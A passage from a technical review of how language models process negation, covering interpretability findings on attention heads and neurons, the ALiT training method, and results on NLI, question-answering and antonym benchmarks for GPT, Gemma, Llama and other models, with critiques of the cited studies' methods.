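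*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different patching metrics and procedures can lead to different interpretations, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a result applies only to the kind of prompt tested. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), for example, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues used patching to identify a few attention heads in GPT-2 Small, mostly in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive to negation on the team's own template sentences, but slightly more sensitive on a public set of 360 pairs. They regard both results as evidence for one negation circuit. But because the effect reversed when the test sentences changed, it is weak evidence that the heads process negation in general.

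### The route from "not" to the answer

For their main analysis, Yoon and colleagues patched Gemma 3-12B on 1,540 pairs where it had switched to a suitable alternative. Patching the direct route from "not" to the last position caused a shift of only 1.3%. Information went first from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of" (15.1%, in layers 8 to 11). It then went from these and other words to the last position (21.9% each, in layers 22 to 25).

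Zhou and colleagues found a similar route in Llama 3.1-8B. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect the "not" almost perfectly from the activations at the end of the negated phrase ("amphibian"), and attention around layer 14 carried the result to the end of the prompt. A third study, *How Language Models Compute Negation*, found that Gemma 3 and Qwen3 also combine negation with the relation in question first and only later pass the result to the final position. Three teams found this sequence using different prompts and methods, which makes it the best supported part of the mechanism.

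In Gemma 3-12B, negation changed the activations at the last position in a similar direction whatever the question, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change (1 would mean identical directions). Yoon and colleagues call this direction the negation signal. When they subtracted the mean change at layer 24, the model returned to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction.

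The evidence outside the Gemma family is weaker. The same procedure raised the rate from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3-4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 19.6% to 19.7% in Llama 3.1-8B. Repeating the subtraction at an earlier layer for each step of the answer did produce a shift of 21.0% in Llama, so it may have a similar signal in a different place.

### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

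The signal triggers three changes, according to Yoon and colleagues. Some attention heads draw less on "Spain", so they retrieve "Madrid" less strongly. Others draw more on "the capital of", which supports cities in general. Some neurons then promote specific cities, such as "Paris", and tend to promote the same ones no matter which city the model should exclude.

To test this, the researchers returned five attention heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without "not". Changing the heads alone removed 21.4% of the effect of "not", changing the neurons alone removed 24.7%, and changing both removed 35.2%. Random sets of the same size removed about 2% or less. The selected components therefore matter, but nearly two thirds of the effect remained, so much of the mechanism lies elsewhere in the model.

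The evidence for the three roles is uneven. Restoring what one head drew from "Spain" and similar words made the original answer only about 14% more probable. The evidence for the category role is more problematic because the results conflict. According to the main text, removing the category heads weakens answers across the whole category. In the appendix, however, removing one of these heads made the original answer more probable and the alternative less so, which suggests that the head suppresses the original answer. The neurons appear to have two effects. Returning them to their un-negated values made the original answer more probable and the alternative less so, which fits the proposed role, but doubling their response to "not" made both answers less probable, the original by far more.

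Zhou and colleagues compared two ways a model might process "not". It might suppress whatever fits the negated word, or it might construct a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". They projected the output of the middle attention layers onto the vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens, and used another language model to identify related words among the ten that each layer promoted or suppressed most. They found promoted words related to the whole negated phrase for over 80% of prompts, such as "inland" for "not located near the ocean", and suppressed words related to the part after "not" for over 30%. They conclude that models do both, and that construction plays the larger part.

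The 80% figure calls for some caution because each prompt had 90 chances of a match, with ten words in each of nine layers, and the judging model was instructed to count "Remaining" as evidence of "not biodegradable". Without a comparable count for affirmative prompts, it is unclear how many matches would occur without the negation. The comparison with suppression is fairer because both counts used the same procedure.

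Both studies find that models suppress the negated answer and promote an alternative. Yoon and colleagues find that the alternative is a stock answer, while Zhou and colleagues find that it is built from the meaning of the negated phrase. Differences between the prompts may explain much of this disagreement. "Not a gas" suggests solids and liquids, so a model can construct a useful alternative from the phrase itself. With "not the capital of Spain", no particular answer stands out, and the model has to exclude a city that the prompt never names. A stock answer works well there unless it is the excluded city.

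When a prompt names what the model should avoid, the mention itself makes suppression harder. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, reported that "do not mention X" makes X more likely, and traced this to a small set of amplifying heads in the middle layers. But their neutral prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word X, so the increase may come from reading X rather than from the prohibition. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) separates the two. The concept was easiest to recover from a model's activations after a plain mention, harder after an instruction to suppress it, and much harder when it was absent. Negation apparently weakens the model's representation of a concept but doesn't remove it.

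### Why the original answer survives

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to late attention layers, which raise the score of "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian", even though the prompt contains "not". They tested this by restricting attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that the last position could attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no meaning. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, to between 64% and 69% (last column of their results above). Accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level by the layer where the restriction worked best.

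These gains are somewhat inflated because the team chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts. Even so, Llama's error rate fell only from 49.5% to 32.2%, which leaves about two thirds of its errors unexplained by late attention. The team also tested OLMo 2 at successive points in training. The model was sensitive to negation from an early stage, but its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on before recovering and levelling off. The team suspects that the shortcut forms during this early period. The dip resembles the U-shaped curves that other researchers found as models grew larger.

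Yoon and colleagues attribute these errors to a weak response to negation inside the model. In PopQA and RippleEdits cases where Gemma 3-12B changed its answer, one head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% under negation. Where the model repeated its answer, attention fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. The researchers then artificially strengthened the response in 606 cases where the model had repeated its answer, which corrected many of the errors but fewer than half. Removing what five heads drew from the answer-related words left 94.9% of the answers unchanged, doubling the neurons' response left 58.6% unchanged, and doing both left 57.6% unchanged.

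The two explanations are compatible, because the model gives an answer whenever the support for it exceeds the push against it. Both teams corrected a substantial minority of errors, one by reducing the support and the other by increasing the push. Neither team has explained why confident answers are harder to change. Yoon and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that the heads which retrieve the original answer support it more strongly in cases where the model goes on to fail. They found no sign of this in any of four models, and in Gemma 3-4B the heads supported the answer less strongly in those cases.

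### Training a stronger response

Yoon and colleagues nevertheless used the link with confidence to design a training method, ALiT, which exaggerates the model's own response to "not":

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

They choose the smallest β, from 1 up to a cap of 20, that gives some other word as large a lead over the original answer as the original answer had without "not". Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 without "not", and 8 and 7 with it. "Madrid" led by 4, so "Paris" must now lead by 4. This takes a β of about 2.7, which puts "Paris" at 8.7 and "Madrid" at 4.7. A more confident original answer has a larger lead, so it needs a larger correction. During training, a penalty also discourages changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

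After they trained Gemma 3-12B on PopQA pairs, its change rate on PopQA questions not used in training rose from 58.1% to 96.6%, while its average on four tests of general ability fell from 78.0% to 77.7%. On the other five benchmarks, they compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a chosen alternative, unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, and DPO trains the model to prefer an alternative to the original answer. Answer diversity is the share of answers in each category that differ from the most common one.

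| Training method | Answer change | Category preserved | Answer diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

All four methods made the model change its answer far more often, so the high change rate does not confirm the team's diagnosis. ALiT's advantage was keeping the answers relevant and varied. Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model a few stock replies, and the other two methods often produced the wrong kind of answer. The team did not compare ALiT with a version that uses the same margin for every question, which would have shown whether adjusting for confidence helps.

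ALiT's reported change rates also need correcting or explaining. They were 40.2% on questions where the original answer was the model's stock answer and 67.1% on the rest. Both are well below the overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6%, which is impossible if all these figures cover the same questions. It therefore remains unclear how much ALiT reduces negation bias.

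## Judging what follows from a negated sentence

A question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of correct answers, which makes errors hard to count. Natural language inference (NLI) tests avoid this problem because each item has one correct label. Most of the GPT scores on these tests come from models that OpenAI has since withdrawn, but the tests distinguish several ways that "not" can affect an inference.

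### What four tests isolate

| Test | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegNLI | They watched me constantly for weeks. | They did not leave me on my own for weeks. | entailment |
| MoNLI | The man does not own a dog. | The man does not own a mammal. | not entailment |
| NaN-NLI | Not all people have had the opportunities you have had. | Some people have not had the opportunities you have had. | entailment |
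| ScoNe (shortened) | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse. | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a racehorse. | not entailment |

NegNLI covers the simplest case. Hossain and colleagues built its 4,500 pairs in 2020 by taking pairs from three general NLI datasets (SNLI, MNLI and RTE) and adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. A model can get a pair wrong for reasons other than the negation. In the example, it also has to work out that people who watch somebody constantly do not leave that person alone.

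MoNLI removes most of that background by using pairs of sentences that differ by a single noun. When the sentences contain "not", the model has to reverse the usual direction of entailment to label the pair correctly.

*Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) introduces NaN-NLI, which tests scope, the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. In "Not the first time that they pulled that off", "not" applies only to "the first time", so they did pull it off. The hypotheses in the benchmark's 258 pairs reflect ways people might misread such sentences.

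*ScoNe* (She, Potts and colleagues, 2023) combines direction and scope. It expands each of 1,202 negated MoNLI pairs into a set of six, in which zero, one or two negations apply to the noun that changes. "Horse" follows from "racehorse" when zero or two negations apply to the noun, and "racehorse" follows from "horse" when one does. In the cowboy example, the two negations cancel out, so somebody who fell off a horse did not necessarily fall off a racehorse.

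### GPT-3 and InstructGPT

Truong and colleagues ran the first three tests with zero-shot prompts and reported NegNLI results separately for each source dataset. "Reminded" means the prompt began with "The question requires reasoning about negation."

| Test | Chance | GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | InstructGPT, reminded | FLAN-T5-XXL, reminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
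| SNLI-neg | 33% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| MNLI-neg | 33% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| RTE-neg | 50% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| NaN-NLI | 33% | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% | 37.6% |
| MoNLI | 50% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-3 was clearly above chance only on NaN-NLI. InstructGPT did much better on every test except MoNLI. The reminder raised its scores on the other tests by three to eight points but lowered its MoNLI score by seven. With only 200 MoNLI items, GPT-3's 54% and InstructGPT's 47% are both consistent with guessing, so the apparent drop between them may be noise. InstructGPT's 40% with the reminder is too low to be explained by guessing. FLAN-T5-XXL scored exactly 50%, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

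### From "no dog" to "no animal"

Truong and colleagues think InstructGPT failed on MoNLI because it carried a valid rule over to sentences where it does not hold. The suspected error has three steps:

1. The model knows that every dog is an animal.
2. It therefore replaces "dog" with "animal", which is valid in "The man owns a dog".
3. It makes the same replacement with "not" in the sentence, and so goes from "does not own a dog" to "does not own an animal".

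The third step fails because negation reverses the direction of entailment. A man whose only pet is a cat doesn't own a dog, but he does own an animal.

As evidence, Truong and colleagues quote an answer in which the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT gives reasoning that leads to this mistake. One explanation from a later model is weak support for a claim about text-davinci-003. The overall score doesn't settle the question either, because its meaning depends on the share of negated pairs. ScoNe is more useful because it reports results for each type of sentence separately.

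### Two negations, one, or none

She and colleagues tried six prompts on text-davinci-003, each with and without solved examples. In the best one, they asked the model to reason before answering. The premises below are shortened, and each hypothesis replaces "horse" with "racehorse". Other pairs swap the nouns, so always giving the same answer would score 50% in every row.

| Negations that apply to "horse" | Premise | If a model ignored negation | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
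|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The cowboy fell off a horse. | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| None (one elsewhere) | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse. | 100% | 88% | 97% |
| None (two elsewhere) | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse. | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Two | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse. | 100% | 72% | 89% |
| One | The cowboy did not fall off a horse. | 0% | 52% | 69% |
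| One (one elsewhere) | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important. | 0% | 46% | 43% |

The few-shot average of 82% is less impressive given that a program that deleted every negation would score 67%. She and colleagues conclude that the model's errors resemble those of such a program. The pattern does point that way, but the model scored 69% and 43% where that program would score 0%, so it did take account of the negation some of the time. It also became less reliable when an irrelevant "not" appeared later in the sentence.

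Prompt wording affected scores about as much as anything in the sentences did. For the plain negated sentence ("One"), a zero-shot prompt that offered "Yes, No, or Maybe" scored 44%, close to the 47% that Truong and colleagues got from the same model with "True, False, or Neither". Rephrasing the item as "If [premise], then [hypothesis]. Is this true?" raised the score to 66%, and adding solved examples to that version lowered it to 36%. One prompt scored exactly 50% in all six conditions, probably only because of how the replies were scored. It ended with "L:" and never asked for a yes or a no, and the scoring program counted any reply without "yes" as "does not follow".

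To find out why prompting failed, She and colleagues wrote 74 sets of three unfinished stories. In one set, Glen "is a fan of learning math", "is not a fan of learning math" or "isn't just a fan of learning math, he's obsessive", and then discovers that his new school requires calculus. text-davinci-003 had to continue each story, and the researchers judged whether the continuation fitted. It did in 92% of cases zero-shot and 95% few-shot, and the rates stayed high when the negation mattered (90% and 100%). They conclude that the model can reason about negation but does so poorly when the task is posed as an NLI prompt.

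The stories show that the model does not simply overlook "not" and that it responds to scope. But they are also easier than the NLI items. To continue a story plausibly, the model only has to work out Glen's attitude to mathematics, whereas the cowboy items require a strict judgement about what must be true. Part of the gap may therefore come from the logic rather than the format.

NLI models trained on one kind of negation learn little about other kinds. She et al. trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on general NLI data, and it scored 5% on ScoNe examples where one negation applied to the noun. Adding MoNLI to the training data raised this score to 100%, but the same model scored 8.9% when two negations applied. It had learned that negation reverses the inference, but not that two reversals cancel out. Adding NegNLI instead of MoNLI raised the one-negation score only to 37%. Training on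 ScoNe itself raised the scores to 100% throughout.

### Negation in longer passages

*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tests what a negated statement implies for the rest of a Wikipedia passage. This is closer to ordinary reading than judging whether "racehorse" follows from "horse", which readers rarely have to do. Crowd workers chose passages containing any of more than 200 negative expressions, from "not" to "in the absence of", and wrote questions about what followed. One passage explains that unprocessed palm oil is deep red because of its carotene. The question is whether a shopper who wants carotene should go by colour and ignore the marketing slogans, and the correct answer is yes.

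The workers also rewrote each passage three times. One version kept the meaning, one removed the negation, and one kept the negative word but changed its scope. For instance, a passage in which tests find that a man is illiterate became one in which tests disprove the assumption that he was illiterate. The full set has 14,182 questions. Besides accuracy, Ravichander and colleagues measured consistency, the share of questions that a model answers correctly for all four versions of the passage.

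| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 47.8% | 1.4% |
| davinci (base GPT-3), few-shot | 52.4% | 5.2% |
| text-davinci-002, few-shot | 60.9% | 20.3% |
| text-davinci-002, few-shot with chain of thought | 66.3% | 27.3% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, trained on CONDAQA | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| People | 91.9% | 81.6% |

Consistency is bound to be lower than accuracy because it requires four answers to be right at once. At davinci's accuracy, four independent answers would all be right about 7.5% of the time. Its actual consistency was lower, at 5.2%, as one would expect of a model that often repeats its answer after an edit has changed the correct one. Even the trained model had this weakness. When it had answered correctly for the original passage, it was right after a change of scope in 91% of cases where the correct answer stayed the same, but only 63% where it changed.

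Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*. They used 275 yes/no questions from CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts, and 159 from HotpotQA. Nearly all the HotpotQA questions ask whether two people or things have something in common. They kept the questions the same and edited the passages so that the right answer flipped.

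| Model | CoQA, original | CoQA, edited | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 88.0% | 61.1% | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 94.2% | 61.5% | 90.0% | 59.7% |

The paper's text gives the losses as about 20% on CoQA and 30% on HotpotQA, but the CoQA scores fell by 27 and 33 points. The paper calls the procedure "negation intervention", but most of the edits involve no negation. Only 72 of the 275 CoQA edits add or remove "no" or "not", and only about 25 make no other change. The models generally coped with those simple cases. The HotpotQA edits replaced facts, for example changing "American" to "Australian".

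Some of the new answers are also debatable. One original passage reported that a door "was apparently kicked in". In the edited version the door is open, "leaving the possibility that the killers had been invited in". The new answer is that nobody broke into the house, but the passage only presents this as a possibility. The results are evidence that these models stuck to an answer after the text had changed, but they are weak evidence about how the models handle "not" in particular.

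### Recognising the negation of a sentence

Two further tests are about whether one sentence is the negation of another, a narrower relation than contradiction. "She was born in France" and "She was born in Italy" cannot both be true, but both can be false, so neither is the negation of the other.

For xNot360, Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023), in *A negation detection assessment of GPTs*, wrote 360 sentence pairs, half of them true negations, and asked, "Is Sentence 2 a negation of Sentence 1?" Their published precision and recall give the number of times each model answered yes:

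| Model | Yes to the 180 negations | Yes to the 180 other pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 180 | 180 | 50.0% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 159 | 121 | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 38 | 63 | 43.1% |
| GPT-4 | 131 | 29 | 78.3% |

GPT-2 gave the same answer every time, and text-davinci-003 tended to do the same. More oddly, gpt-3.5-turbo answered yes more often to the wrong pairs than to the right ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that tuning on human ratings made gpt-3.5-turbo worse at the task. But OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning on such ratings, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

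Conditional sentences caused most of the errors that the three OpenAI models after GPT-2 had in common. One pair was "If a person is granted parole, they can be released from prison early" and "If a person is not granted parole, they cannot be released from prison early". All the models called the second a negation of the first, yet both can be true together. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so its negation is "A and not B".

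Nguyen and colleagues based their answer key on classical logic, but they didn't state this in the prompt. They concede that people find some of the pairs difficult, and they report no human score. In ordinary English, a person might well call "Not studying hard will result in good grades" the negation of "Studying hard will result in good grades", as the models did. GPT-4's score of 78.3% therefore depends both on its skill at negation and on whether it interprets the word "negation" as the answer key does.

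*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) removes much of this ambiguity by putting a definition in the prompt. For each of 1,261 long sentences, mostly from Wikipedia, a model chooses the "standard negation" from four options. For "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", the standard negation is that he did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting. Another option, a "local negation", puts "not" in only one part, as in "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting". The other two options are a paraphrase and a contradiction that contains no negative word.

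With no solved examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was wrong on 46% to 54% of the items, depending on the prompt and the answer format, compared with 75% for random guessing. It chose a local negation in more than 70% of those errors. It chose the paraphrase, which means the same as the original, on 1% to 7% of all items. So it nearly always picked a sentence that conflicted with the original, and its main difficulty was deciding how much of the sentence to negate. It did worst on sentences with two joined clauses, where it chose the local negation about half the time.

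That choice has some basis, since the original sentence is false if he skipped the meeting. But it isn't a correct negation, because it leaves out the case in which he never submitted the report. The answer key also departs from strict logic in places. One sentence describes a school's mascot and adds, in a clause beginning with "while", that two other schools have different ones. To negate it, So and colleagues negate only the first clause, although the original would also be false if it were wrong about either of the other schools. They report that people did well on average but that some found the distinctions hard.

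Five solved examples cut Llama's error rate to between 33% and 37%. Training on 3,772 separate sentence pairs cut it to 21–23% when So and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four sentences. When the model had to reply with a letter instead, the rate was 27% or 36%, depending on the prompt, so part of the gain was lost when the format changed.

In *Thunder-KoNUBench*, Jung, So and colleagues evaluated 47 models on a Korean counterpart and report that performance drops under negation in Korean too.

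### What instruction tuning changed

Truong and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves reasoning with negation far more than increasing model size does. In the GPT-neo family, scaling from 125 million to 6 billion parameters had almost no effect on NLI scores, and the largest model often did worse. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored near chance on most tests, while InstructGPT, listed at the same size, scored well above chance. FLAN-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned model about one sixteenth the size of GPT-3, reportedly outperforms it on most of the tests.

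The comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenAI also classes text-davinci-001, the "GPT-3" here, as instruction-tuned. FLAN-T5-XXL beat it on only two of the five tests (SNLI-neg and RTE-neg), and in the published comparison only FLAN-T5-XXL got the reminder about negation. Size also mattered in other models. UnifiedQA-v2, which was trained on 20 question-answering datasets, scored 55.7% on CONDAQA without solved examples at 220 million parameters and 73.1% at 11 billion.

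No one outside OpenAI knows what the tuning data contained, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT may have trained on similar items. If it did, its scores partly reflect practice on such items. The risk is especially high for NegNLI because its pairs are edited versions of items from widely used public datasets. The failure on MoNLI would fit this explanation, since DeBERTa also learned one pattern of negation but not the next, but it would fit equally well with MoNLI being harder.

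Comparing a base model with its own tuned version avoids some of these problems. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) makes several such comparisons. It uses 381,300 true and false sentences generated from WordNet, a database of relations between words. About two thirds of them contain a negation. The models had to answer "True" or "False". In the example below, "bills" are beaks.

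| Type of sentence | Usual answer | T5-XXL (base) | FLAN-T5-XXL (tuned) | Falcon-40B (base) | Falcon-40B-instruct (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds. | True | 96.6% | 86.1% | 90.9% | 64.3% |
| Bills are never part of birds. | False | 2.8% | 96.1% | 13.9% | 76.8% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies. | False | 0.4% | 94.6% | 11.6% | 71.4% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies. | True | 99.8% | 6.2% | 83.3% | 16.6% |
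| All sentences | | 50.3% | 66.1% | 49.7% | 54.7% |

The base models answered "True" to almost everything. After tuning, FLAN-T5-XXL distinguished true affirmative sentences from false ones, but it answered "False" to nearly every sentence with a negation. On a test without true negated sentences, it would have averaged about 92% and appeared to have mastered negation. Sentences about synonyms and antonyms showed the same bias. In one group of each, FLAN-T5-XXL correctly labelled 98% of the negated synonym sentences, which were false, but only 26% of the negated antonym sentences, which were true.

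Many of the sentences are odd, such as "Bricks are made of clay in no context". When two native speakers rated a sample, one judged only 20% of the sentences to be something a person might say, and the other 46%. They still agreed with the answer key about 90% of the time, so odd wording alone does not explain a score of 6%.

Further training on the dataset raised the score of Vicuna, a tuned chat model with 13 billion parameters, from 57.8% to 95.7%, above the human annotators' score. But when García-Ferrero and colleagues trained a version only on the affirmative sentences, it got about 6% of the negated ones right, and versions trained on one of the dataset's 11 sentence patterns did not generalize to all the others. High scores after training on similar items are therefore weak evidence of a general grasp of negation, which is why it matters that InstructGPT's training data is unknown.

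Thunder-NUBench extends the comparison to base and tuned versions of newer open models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Tuning generally raised accuracy, especially when the prompt set out the procedure step by step, so some of the gain may come from following instructions better. However, some Qwen3 base models did at least as well as their tuned versions. Among the tuned Qwen3 models, accuracy also tended to rise with size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, most clearly when the model had to compare the four options and pick a letter.

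## Opposites and negative prefixes

Most of the negations so far were separate words such as "not" and "never". English can also express an opposite in a single word, either with a different word ("hot" and "cold") or with a prefix ("plausible" and "implausible"). Since there is no separate "not" to overlook, a model that makes an error may not have learned the word's meaning, or may have learned it and failed to apply it.

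### Why opposites look alike in text

Programs that learn word meanings from text rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector, and words with similar contexts got similar vectors. This approach has trouble with opposites because they also occur in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", and most sentences that can contain "hot" can also contain "cold". According to *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019), GloVe's nearest words to "small" include "large" and "big" as well as "tiny" and "little".

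One strong clue in text is that people often mention opposites together. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, measured this in 17.7 million English sentences. For each pair of words, they compared how many sentences contained both with how many would by chance. For example, if two words each appear in 1% of a million sentences, chance would put both in about 100 of them. Among adjectives, 97% of antonym pairs shared sentences at a rate that chance could not explain, compared with 76% of synonym pairs. The association was on average about 19 times as strong for antonyms. Antonyms also appeared closer together in the sentence, and the more common word tended to come first.

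Cao and colleagues note that language models predict antonyms much better than words in other relations, but warn that this may be a shortcut. Because "hot" and "cold" so often appear together, a model can predict "cold" after "hot" without having learned that they are opposites.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained a simple classifier to read the activations of three models and sort word pairs into five groups: synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. At the best layer, the classifier recognised 68% of antonym pairs in Pythia-70M, 73% in GPT-2 and 98% in Llama 3.1 8B. It recognised fewer synonym pairs, at 49%, 54% and 74% respectively. However, the overall similarity between the activations for two words barely separated synonyms from antonyms, so measuring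 only similarity would have suggested that the models confuse them.

The 98% may overstate what Llama has learned about meaning. The pairs came from WordNet, which also lists words like "able" and "unable" as antonyms, and a classifier could recognise these by the prefix. Diera and Scherp also don't claim to show how the model would answer if asked. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found that older, fixed vectors did better on antonyms than ModernBERT, LLaDA and LLaMA. The paper's explanation is that antonymy depends on particular words as well as on meaning. For instance, "hot" is the antonym of "cold" but not of "chill".

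### Naming and recognising antonyms

Truong and colleagues gave the GPT-3-era models two tests on opposites, both from the team that built MKR-NQ. In the first, MWR, the model completes sentences such as "Greed is an antonym of ...". For "greed", the listed wrong answers are "avarice", "desire", "gluttony", "greeds" and "greed" itself. MWR uses the same error score as MKR-NQ, on which higher is worse. The smallest GPT-neo model scored about 0.02, GPT-J-6B 0.125, GPT-3 0.488 and InstructGPT 0.504.

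A model with 125 million parameters has a far lower error score than one with 175 billion, but the sample answers suggest that it is not better at naming opposites. For "Entrance is an antonym of ...", the smallest GPT-neo model answered "interest", which is neither an antonym nor a synonym of "entrance". OPT-6.7B gave the correct answer, "exit". The score would treat these two answers alike, since it counts only words on the list as errors. InstructGPT answered "entrance", which is wrong. MWR can therefore detect a model that repeats the word or offers a synonym, but a low score is not evidence that a model can name an antonym.

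The second test, SAR, avoids this problem by asking whether two given words are antonyms or synonyms. It has 1,000 pairs of each, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | question only | 49.0% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | question only | 50.1% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | question only | 68.7% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | with definitions of both terms | 78.0% |
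| FLAN-T5-XXL | with definitions of both terms | 50.7% |

Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz had earlier reached 92.5% with BERT-large, a far smaller model than GPT-3, after training it explicitly on this distinction. Truong and colleagues conclude that models need such training because predicting the next word does not teach the distinction. But the GPT models were given only the question, so the comparison shows that the task can be learned and is little evidence of what GPT-3 had learned about opposites.

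Diera and Scherp's results also cast doubt on the general conclusion, because GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.1 contained information about antonyms although they had been trained only to predict text. A model may contain such information but be unable to use it to choose between the labels "antonyms" and "synonyms". InstructGPT gained nine points when definitions were added, which suggests that it had some difficulty with the terms themselves. But replacing the terms with "opposite" and "similar" did not help the GPT-neo models, and neither did giving them ten solved examples.

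### From "plausible" to "implausible"

A prefix makes it possible to reverse a question by changing a single word. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*. (They are a different team from the Ye and colleagues who compared the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.) They tested 31 models on three kinds of short argument:

- **Sports:** a person plays a certain sport, and an action happens in that sport, so it is plausible that the person did it.
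- **Occupations:** a person has a certain job, and a description applies to people in that job, so it applies to the person.
- **Weights:** one animal is heavier than a second, which is heavier than a third, so the first is heavier than the third.

The prompt contained three solved examples, then the question and the complete reasoning up to "So the answer is", and the model only had to add "yes" or "no". One question was whether "Harrison Bullock was safe at first" is plausible, given that Bullock plays turboglide and that getting out at first happens in turboglide. Turboglide is an invented sport, so the model could not rely on having read about it. In roughly half of the items, the argument fails, for instance because the action belongs to a different sport.

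The four settings add one difficulty at a time:

| Setting | Names in the question | Word in the solved examples | Word in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | real | plausible | plausible |
| FIC | invented | plausible | plausible |
| FICNEG | invented | implausible | implausible |
| FICNEG-O | invented | plausible | implausible |

The examples used real people and sports in every setting. In place of "plausible" and "implausible", the team also used nine other pairs, such as "reasonable" and "unreasonable", and averaged the results. Besides accuracy, they reported the no-ratio, the share of items to which a model answered "no". A model that answered everything correctly would have a no-ratio of about 50%. These are the results for sports:

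| Model | BASE | FIC | FICNEG | FICNEG-O | No-ratio in FICNEG-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) | 99.0% | 56.7% | 92.3% | 66.6% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) | 99.7% | 59.8% | 72.8% | 36.6% | 87.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 99.9% | 81.6% | 87.2% | 28.0% | 64.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 99.8% | 84.9% | 99.0% | 4.9% | 50.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 93.7% | 63.6% | 58.6% | 49.5% | 100.0% |

Only GPT-4 of the 31 models scored above chance in FICNEG-O, and it did so on all three kinds of argument (75.7% for occupations and 77.8% for weights).

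A model can match LLaMA-30B's 99.0% in FICNEG while ignoring the word "implausible", even though the examples contain it. In those examples, the answer is "no" whenever the two sports match, and the model can copy that rule. The examples in FICNEG-O follow the opposite rule, so copying it gives the wrong answer every time. A model that only copied would score 100% in FICNEG and 0% in FICNEG-O, and LLaMA-30B's scores were very close to these.

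### Ignoring the prefix or favouring "no"

Accuracy and the no-ratio together reveal which items a model got wrong. Of the 1,000 sports items in FICNEG-O, 505 had "yes" as the correct answer. If a is the number of correct answers and n the number of "no" answers, then

correct "no" answers = (a + n − 505) / 2

For GPT-3.5, this is (366 + 871 − 505) / 2 = 366. Every one of its correct answers was a "no", and all 129 of its "yes" answers were wrong. The same calculation for the other models, and for the un-negated questions in FIC, gives the share of "yes" answers to each kind of item:

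| Model | Same sport, "plausible?" | Same sport, "implausible?" | Different sports, "plausible?" | Different sports, "implausible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
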